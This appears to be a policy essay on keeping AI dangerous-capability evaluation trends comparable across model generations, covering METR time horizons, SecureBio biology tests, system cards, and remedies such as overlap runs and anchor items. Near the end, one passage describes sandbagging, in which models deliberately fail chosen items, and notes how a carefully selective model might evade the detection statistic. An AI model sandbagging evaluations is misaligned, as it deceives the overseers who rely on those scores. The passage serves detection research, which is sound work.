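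The re-estimates let readers compare models on the same suite, which system cards often don't allow. Comparing GPT-5's horizon on the old suite with Opus 4.5's on the new one would show a 2.3-fold gain, but the gain is only 1.5-fold when both are measured on the new suite.

METR also separated the effect of the tasks from the effect of the software, which developers seldom do. It ran three models on both sets of tasks with both sets of software. The horizons are again in minutes.

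| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Switching to the new tasks raised o3's result by 22 minutes with the old software and 41 minutes with the new. Switching to the new software lowered the result by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones, so the change in tasks had the larger effect. The design, which tests each set of tasks with each software, resembles NAEP's bridge studies.

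METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so the long trend line joins their old estimates to new ones for later models. The line's doubling time is still about 196 days, but this is weak evidence that changing the suite made no difference, because the three oldest points are the same in both versions.

Even the enlarged suite was soon too easy. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in a penalty used to fit the curves. The correction shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. METR said that as the suite saturated, the results were becoming more sensitive to choices about how to fit the curves. METR and Epoch AI also built a set of longer tasks, MirrorCode, but models had partly saturated it before it was finished.

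In May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its public chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On the chart's page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR also cautions readers not to treat the chart as a complete record. METR takes at least one or two weeks to test a model and skips some releases. Its most recent list of missing models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

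To elicit each new model's best performance, METR tries it on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a harness that suits it and then checks whether it had enough tokens. This brings the score closer to the model's best, but some of the trend may come from better harnesses. AISI's fixed setup avoids that problem but underestimates the newest models. The two trends are still similar. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, compared with AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months for hacking.

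On 20 November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It uses tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. No model reached the standard for work that requires judgement.

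That figure does not necessarily mean that progress has sped up since January. On the January suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days counting from 2023 and 89 days (about 2.9 months) counting from 2024. Changing the starting year therefore affected the estimate more than changing the suite had.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, helps show which of METR's numbers are dependable. It accounted for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. Including people's failed attempts lengthened them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have used stronger people for the harder tasks. The analysis did not test for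 this possible bias, which could affect the trend as well as the horizons.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used item response theory to estimate how difficult 228 tasks were for 26 AI models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed most of this range between late 2023 and early 2025, so METR's chart may exaggerate progress in that period. A steady doubling time since then would mean that the underlying ability has been growing faster.

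### SecureBio's biology tests

In biology, SecureBio comes closest to providing the series that system cards lack. It gives models from several companies the same sets of questions, publishes the scores by name and keeps a public dashboard of the trends. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it could use its earlier assessment of GPT-6 Astra as a baseline.

In SecureBio's testing, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly 3 points more than its predecessor. Four variants of the new model with different safeguards scored between about 59% and 62%, so the gain is no larger than the variation among them. The new model also did slightly better than the old one on a test about human pathogens, but worse on one test of molecular biology and one of highly specialised biology. On a test of evading the screening of DNA orders, the new model scored 69.8% and the old one 72.8%, both without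 biological safeguards. SecureBio therefore reported no step up in ability, which would be much harder to conclude from OpenAI's changing set of tests.

The longer trend is still upward. In spring 2025 the best model, o3, scored 43.8% on the virology test. If SecureBio scored both models the same way, the best result has risen about 17 points in 19 months.

SecureBio has also revised the test to make shortcuts less useful, and it ran both Astra models on both versions. The scores and the gain between models were about the same on the two versions, so readers can move to the new one without losing the comparison. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the scores, but this correction is imperfect because the questions a model refuses may be easier or harder for it than the rest.

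Existing tests also suit the short time evaluators have. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. OpenAI provided updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio finished its report on 13 November, and the model came out on 17 November. Evaluators could repeat an old test in that time, but few could design and validate a new one.

### The American and European bodies

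The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has published much less that could form a series. In late 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 jointly with AISI. The next joint assessment in AISI's list of publications is from July 2026. It found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was behind the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

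CAISI had addressed the same question in September 2025, when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones across 19 benchmarks. Comparisons like these show which country's models are ahead at one time. They would also show a trend if CAISI repeated them with the same tests and some of the same models, but it has focused on the gap between countries. CAISI also tests unreleased American models, as it did with Opus 4.5, and the public usually learns about the results only from the developer's card.

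The EU AI Office depends mainly on developers' own reports, although the AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models itself. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice send the office a report on each model that could pose a systemic risk, and these reports may contain more detail than the public cards. If a developer changed its tests between two models, the office has the same difficulty comparing them as any other reader, unless it asks for more information or runs a test itself. The full reports are confidential, and so is any trend the office finds in them.

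### When a card is thin or missing

Without a series of scores, readers often rely on continuity with earlier models, as with the card for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's staff survey was weak evidence of safety, because the model could have passed even if almost half of the respondents had said it could do a junior researcher's job. Even a quarter saying so would have been a substantial sign of danger. The card also had no clear threshold for hacking.

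Anthropic's verdicts were probably still right. But a reader who accepted them had to assume that Opus 4.5 was not a big increase in scale over previous Claude models, and to look for support in outside evidence such as METR's time horizon. This reasoning works only while progress is smooth, and five months later Mythos Preview was far above AISI's trend for hacking.

Sometimes the best-performing product has no system card. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 without separate cards. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), by Parv Mahajan and a co-author, describes how they came across this problem. They meant to run LAB-Bench, the set of biology tests, on GPT-5.2 Thinking but accidentally used the Pro version, which cost them $6,000. It did much better than they expected. On questions about scientific figures, it scored 78.3%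 without tools, about as well as Opus 4.6 did with tools two months later. They looked for official safety results to compare with theirs and found none.

After readers objected, they added that a Pro model is probably the ordinary model with extra software that runs several lines of reasoning and picks the best answer. They had also learned that people had raised the same concern about o3-pro. If so, the gain came from elicitation, not from an untested new model. The gain still matters because people can use the whole system, not just the model inside it. OpenAI had run the biology tests on GPT-5's Pro version, reasoning that the extra computing could raise scores and that the ordinary version was near the High threshold. The tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking don't measure how much the extra software would add.

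Outsiders can run public tests on released models for a few thousand dollars. They can't do so before release, and safeguards may make the public model refuse the most relevant questions.

Others compare the cards by hand. The Future of Life Institute tabulated the tests that eight developers reported for one leading model each in late 2025. Five of the eight reported nothing on automated AI research, and three reported nothing on hacking. Even where developers seemed to use the same test, the versions differed. Four of them reported results on SecureBio's virology questions, but Anthropic and OpenAI used a version with images, Google DeepMind used a single-choice version, and xAI used a text-only version. The table shows who tested what, but it can't show a trend because it includes only one model per company.

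For *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 cards and supporting documents totaling about 476,000 words, which would take about 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. They found that developers reported different tests, and used different tools, subsets and reasoning settings even when the tests had the same name. The project's website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, summarizes 28 models from nine companies as trading cards, including nine OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-6 Astra. A tool like this makes missing results easier to notice, but it can't supply an old model's score on a new test if nobody ran that test on the model.

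### What the law requires

Going by their published terms, none of the main laws and codes requires a developer to repeat an earlier test, publish an older model's score beside the new one, or explain how its test methods have changed since the last model.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring developers to disclose when they change tests between models. Developers that sign it must run state-of-the-art evaluations, and when they update their report on a model, they must include a log of what they changed and why. The log covers successive reports on one model, so developers need not record in it that they gave the next model a different test. The requirement to use state-of-the-art methods may encourage developers to replace tests sooner.

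The Code contains something like a comparator rule. Developers can do less work on a model that is as safe as one they have already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks. The rule does not apply when dangerous abilities have increased, which is when readers most need the comparison. The developer must then do a full assessment and can choose new tests for it.

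California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model, but they can use different tests each time. If they make a material change to their safety framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That would probably cover a rewritten capability threshold, but not a decision to drop Cybench. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might apply to a chart that presented scores from two different tests as one trend, but would not apply to a developer that published no comparison.

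The version of New York's RAISE Act passed by the legislature in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. Those records would have helped evaluators repeat a test on the next model. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is closer to California's and focuses on published frameworks and incident reports.

The US testing framework of June 2026 could do more, since it is meant to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. However, the executive order behind it describes it as voluntary. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether officials give each model the same tests.

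### Whether a private series is enough

The loss of trends in system cards arguably matters little, because government institutes with private access already have what they need. AISI's work gives this some support. In 2026 it found that the leading open-weight models were as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Its internal tests in 2025 had put the lag at 6 to 10 months. Calculating the lag required comparable scores for several generations of closed models. AISI also works with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses, so the results can be useful even if the public never sees the scores. Secrecy also helps keep test questions out of training data.

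This argument is much stronger for hacking in Britain than for other risks and countries. AISI's publication list up to October 2026 includes several later comparisons of cyber ability but no obvious update to the biology trend of December 2025. AISI's access to unreleased models depends largely on voluntary arrangements with the companies. Its private tests also saturate, as the time-horizon suite did.

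Publication can also be slow. AISI had its estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time in February and published it in May. At that rate, the length of task that models can handle grows by more than half in three months. Until May, companies deciding how quickly to improve their defences would have been using the older estimate of 8 months.

A private series also can't settle a public disagreement about a developer's judgement. When Anthropic or OpenAI concludes that a model is below a threshold, an institute may know that the scores have risen sharply, but outsiders have to trust both the company and the institute. The institutes could publish more without helping attackers much. SecureBio already publishes scores for named models on dangerous subjects without printing the questions, and AISI did the same for hacking in May.

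## Proposals for keeping a series unbroken, and what they cost

Most ways of keeping a series unbroken are already in use in school testing, at METR or occasionally at the developers. They need no new statistical methods, but they take staff time and computing, and some require a developer to disclose more than it does now.

### Overlap runs

In an overlap run, evaluators give both the old test and its replacement to at least two generations of models. They use the first generation's scores to link the two tests and the second's to check that link. METR did this for 14 models when it enlarged its suite, and SecureBio ran both Astra models on the old and new versions of its virology test. OpenAI came close to an overlap run with its Critical-level biology tests in September 2026.

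How precisely a developer can link an old test to its replacement depends heavily on when it introduces the new one. On a 100-question test like the ones in the worked example, the standard error of a model's estimated ability is 0.25 when the model scores 80%, about 0.46 at 95% and 1.0 at 99%. A developer that waits until 99% therefore gets a much less precise link, which is what happened with OpenAI's refusal tests in 2025. If OpenAI had started using the harder set a year or so earlier, with models that still failed a fair share of the old one, it might have been able to link the two series.

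The replacement also needs some easier items. OpenAI chose its 63 hacking challenges for their difficulty, so a much older model such as o3 would probably have scored close to zero. A few dozen easier challenges would have shown OpenAI nothing about its newest model but could have linked the new set to results going back to 2024.

A developer can give the replacement test to older models months before a launch, while it is still writing the test, so that only the new model's runs have to fit into the launch period. For automated tests, this is a good answer to the usual objection that staff have no time to retest older models before a launch. METR estimates that the roughly 1,000 runs in one of its evaluations should take about a day, but in practice they take a week or two because the software breaks, tasks need repair and people have to check for cheating. The answer is much weaker for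 trials with volunteers, since repeating a trial with an older model means recruiting another dozen biologists for several days.

### A secret set of anchor items

A developer could also keep some questions the same in every version of a test, never publish them, and report the score on them separately. METR already has the material for this, since it keeps about 85% of its tasks private and carried around 100 tasks into its enlarged suite unchanged.

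The set may not have to be large. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models on eight public safety tests, mostly of refusals and truthfulness, with more than 5,000 prompts in total. Three fixed sets of 25 prompts, together less than 2% of the total, were enough to recover the three underlying traits the researchers had found. When a program chose each prompt based on the model's earlier answers, about ten prompts could recover the full score on several of the tests. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports similar reductions in the number of prompts, roughly a hundredfold on some tests but smaller on tests whose items all separate models about equally well.

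These savings depend on knowing which items separate models best, and finding that out takes results from many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and analysed each separately to see whether the estimates agreed. On AdvBench, a test of refusing harmful requests, the 25 items with the steepest slopes, meaning those that seemed to separate models best, in one half kept only 28% of their estimated slope in the other half under an ordinary fit. Adding statistical constraints raised that to 68%. A developer that has run a private biology test on ten of its own models has far less data, and would do better to keep a larger and more varied set than to look for the best 25 items.

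Small sets also measure ability less precisely as models improve. With a slope of 1, 25 items give a standard error of 0.4 for a model whose ability matches their difficulty, but 0.9 for a model 3 units above it. The anchor therefore needs items of widely varying difficulty, and the developer has to add harder ones before the old ones stop being useful.

Leakage is the main risk. When METR tests open-weight models on its private tasks, it uses only hosting companies that retain no data. An evaluator testing a closed model has to send the questions to the developer's servers and rely on the developer's promises. Evaluators can't rule out a leak, but they can look for one by adding fresh questions of the same kind. If scores rise much faster on the anchor than on the fresh questions, the anchor has probably leaked. OpenAI ran a similar check on ExploitBench by testing GPT-6 Astra on newer flaws.

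### Re-running and re-grading earlier models

If only the grader or the list of questions has changed, the developer can mark the older model's saved answers by the new rules without running the model again. This takes very little effort. OpenAI could have reported GPT-5.6 Sol's virology score on the 322 questions that remained after it cut the test from 350. Anthropic could have applied its corrected script to Claude Mythos Preview's DNA designs to show readers how much of the jump from zero pathogens to seven was real.

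When a harness changes, developers have to rerun the older models, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6 after fixing the context-length bug. They can't just apply one correction factor to all the older scores, because a new harness can affect models differently. When METR moved its old tasks to new software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. Some of that is noise, but a task-by-task comparison found that two of the five models METR checked, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software.

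Safeguards can distort a trend as much as a harness can. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies test each model with and without its safeguards. The proposal is meant to show how much danger the safeguards remove, but the results without safeguards would also make a better series. Refusals had a large effect on GPT-6 Astra's tacit knowledge score, and this would matter less if the score were reported beside one from a version that hardly refuses.

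Such versions are not perfect either. Bowen and colleagues point out that Anthropic described one as "low-refusal" without saying how often it refused. McCaslin and colleagues note that on two of the chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's o1 card, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without, so training a model not to refuse may make it somewhat less capable.

When the scoring rule changes, a developer can publish the results under both rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) does this for HealthBench, a test of medical answers in which longer answers tend to score higher. It gives four models' scores with and without a correction for length, and states the size of the correction, which is 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 on the version for clinicians. Readers who have older, uncorrected scores can compare them with the new uncorrected ones.

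### Version numbers and change logs

METR's results page keeps both versions of its time horizons, numbered 1.0 and 1.1, with a dated list of updates. When METR released version 1.1, it also explained that it had revised 53 tasks, changing the definition of 27, the estimated human time for 13, and both for another 13. Most of the revisions and removals dealt with tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. OpenAI gives a general warning about comparing its cards but doesn't list the changes.

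Whoever changes a test can log the change in a few sentences. With such a log, readers would know why the virology test lost 28 questions and why the expert baseline on ProtocolQA went from 57% to 54%. A log cannot show how much a change moved the scores, so it does not replace a re-run. It need not reveal anything dangerous, since an entry such as "removed 28 ambiguous questions" would not help an attacker.

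STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is the natural place to require such a log. It has 28 criteria in six groups, but only 23 can apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. A card can meet each criterion fully, partly or not at all. In October 2025 Reed and colleagues compared the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. All three cards came out before it did.

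Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more cards, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No card met the other seven. All three cards lacked example questions, full details of the elicitation and a concrete statement of which results would have changed the verdict. No single test was reported as fully as these totals suggest. For their best-reported tests, the o3 and Opus 4 cards each at least partly met 11 criteria, and the Gemini card met five. The cards also left out different details. For SecureBio's virology test, only Google gave confidence intervals, while only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. Reed and colleagues had the impression that cards were becoming more detailed over time, so later ones might do better.

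McCaslin and colleagues deliberately limited STREAM to what a single document contains, and none of its criteria requires a developer to say what has changed since its last card. The closest criteria cover departures from the test designer's method, the exact model version, and how a developer chose questions for a shortened test. A reader comparing two compliant cards would find many differences from these details, but both cards could earn full marks even if their scores could not be compared.

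The standard also does not require a comparison model when a card has a human baseline. McCaslin and colleagues prefer human baselines because, if developers compare models only with other models, each one may look just slightly more capable than the last while the absolute level of capability becomes dangerous. This is a good reason to include human scores, but not to leave out the earlier model.

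One more criterion would fill the gap. Developers would report what has changed in the test since the last card and what the previous model scores under the new conditions. Reporting the changes would fit easily into a standard meant to add little work. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were often enough when they wrote example answers for their own criteria. Scoring the previous model again may need new runs, and developers would probably resist that more.

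### Results for each item

A developer could also publish whether each model passed or failed each numbered item, without publishing the items themselves. This would have partly repaired Anthropic's Cybench series, in which the number of challenges shrank from one system card to the next. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview must have shared at least 31 of the 40 challenges, so readers could have compared the models on those.

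METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so outsiders can check whether its conclusions depend on the statistical method. METR found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower estimates of recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raise estimates of their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

Item-level results can also expose some kinds of sandbagging. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an improbable pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extremely cautious on only one category of harmful request, or only after a trigger phrase. Their statistic detected at least 80% of these cases, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. The test used refusals, and the models were following simple instructions, so a model that chose its failures carefully might escape detection. The statistic also misses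 a model that changes its behaviour on every item, because the pattern of answers then looks normal. To detect this, the researchers compared the model's estimated ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate for the same model, which is possible only if someone has kept comparable results.

Full solutions contain more information than passes and fails, but they are harder to share. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tried its pairwise comparisons on six closed models in coding, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, with the reasoning hidden. The predictions beat a weak baseline for all six. Partial transcripts may therefore be worth giving to an outside evaluator, at least in coding.

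McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the details of hazardous material to a government institute or another independent body, as do Bowen and colleagues. Under STREAM, that body also confirms in the card what it has seen. Reed and colleagues add that a single redacted example question reveals little and is unlikely to contaminate a test. These measures mostly address the concern about dangerous content, but readers then have to trust the outside body.

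### Access to retired models

Outside evaluators can't re-run a model that its developer has withdrawn. *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history*, an early proposal published in *Nature Communications* in 2024, argues that developers should be able to restrict outdated models in ways that still allow research across versions. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models "for ongoing and comparative studies".

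Anthropic has at least kept open the option of testing its old models later. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that paying users can still use it, although retirement normally ends public access.

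Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. This is a fair argument against serving every old model to the public year-round, but a much weaker one against lending a model to an evaluator for two weeks when a test changes. Running old weights on newer systems may still take some engineering.

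Evaluators could ask for access to the previous model as part of their normal terms. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard it helped write with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Under AEF-1, SecureBio asks for versions of an unreleased model close to the one the developer will deploy, and for versions without safeguards. It could request the previous model at the same time.

If a developer has deleted a model's weights, nobody can give the model a new test. The best protection is to test models before they become unavailable. Before OpenAI withdrew an early GPT-4 version and o1-preview, METR ran both on its new tasks using its old software. Evaluators who save a model's answers can at least re-grade them later.

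### When the threat has changed

An unchanging test may eventually measure a danger that no longer matters much. Capture-the-flag challenges were a reasonable test of hacking in 2024, but by 2026 models could attack whole networks. A developer could follow NAEP's example and run a stable test alongside one that changes, using the first to track the trend and the second to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

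The objection that is hardest to answer satisfactorily is that linking the old and new tests fails if the new threat requires a different skill. The developer can then only say that the old series has ended, and run a few older models on the new test so that the next series starts with more than one point.

### A specimen replacement notice

This notice, for an invented hacking test and two invented models, contains about the least that a reader needs.

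> Harbour 2.0 replaces Harbour 1.3. Both measure whether a model can break into simulated company networks without help, but they have no challenges in common. On Harbour 1.3, Model 3 solved 96 of 120 challenges (80%, standard error 4 points) and Model 4 solved 111 (92.5%, standard error 2 points). At least four of the nine challenges Model 4 failed are faulty. On Harbour 2.0, Model 3 solved 36 of 100 challenges and Model 4 solved 66, each with a standard error of 5 points. The score that indicates High capability is 90% on Harbour 1.3 and 60% on Harbour 2.0, and the developer set the 60% mark before it tested Model 4. All four results are for the launch version of each model with cyber safeguards off, using harness 7, grader 2, one attempt per challenge and at most 5 million tokens. Neither model refused any challenge. The last card used harness 6, with which Model 3 solved 89 of the 120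 challenges in Harbour 1.3 (74%). Model 5 will take both tests. The annex lists passes and failures by challenge number. The challenges are private, but a government institute has inspected them and confirms this notice.

Model 4's odds of solving a challenge are about 3.1 times Model 3's on the old test and 3.5 times on the new one. These two estimates of the improvement are consistent within their margins of error. Without the notice, readers would have seen only the 74% on Model 3's card and the 66% on Model 4's, which would have looked like a decline.
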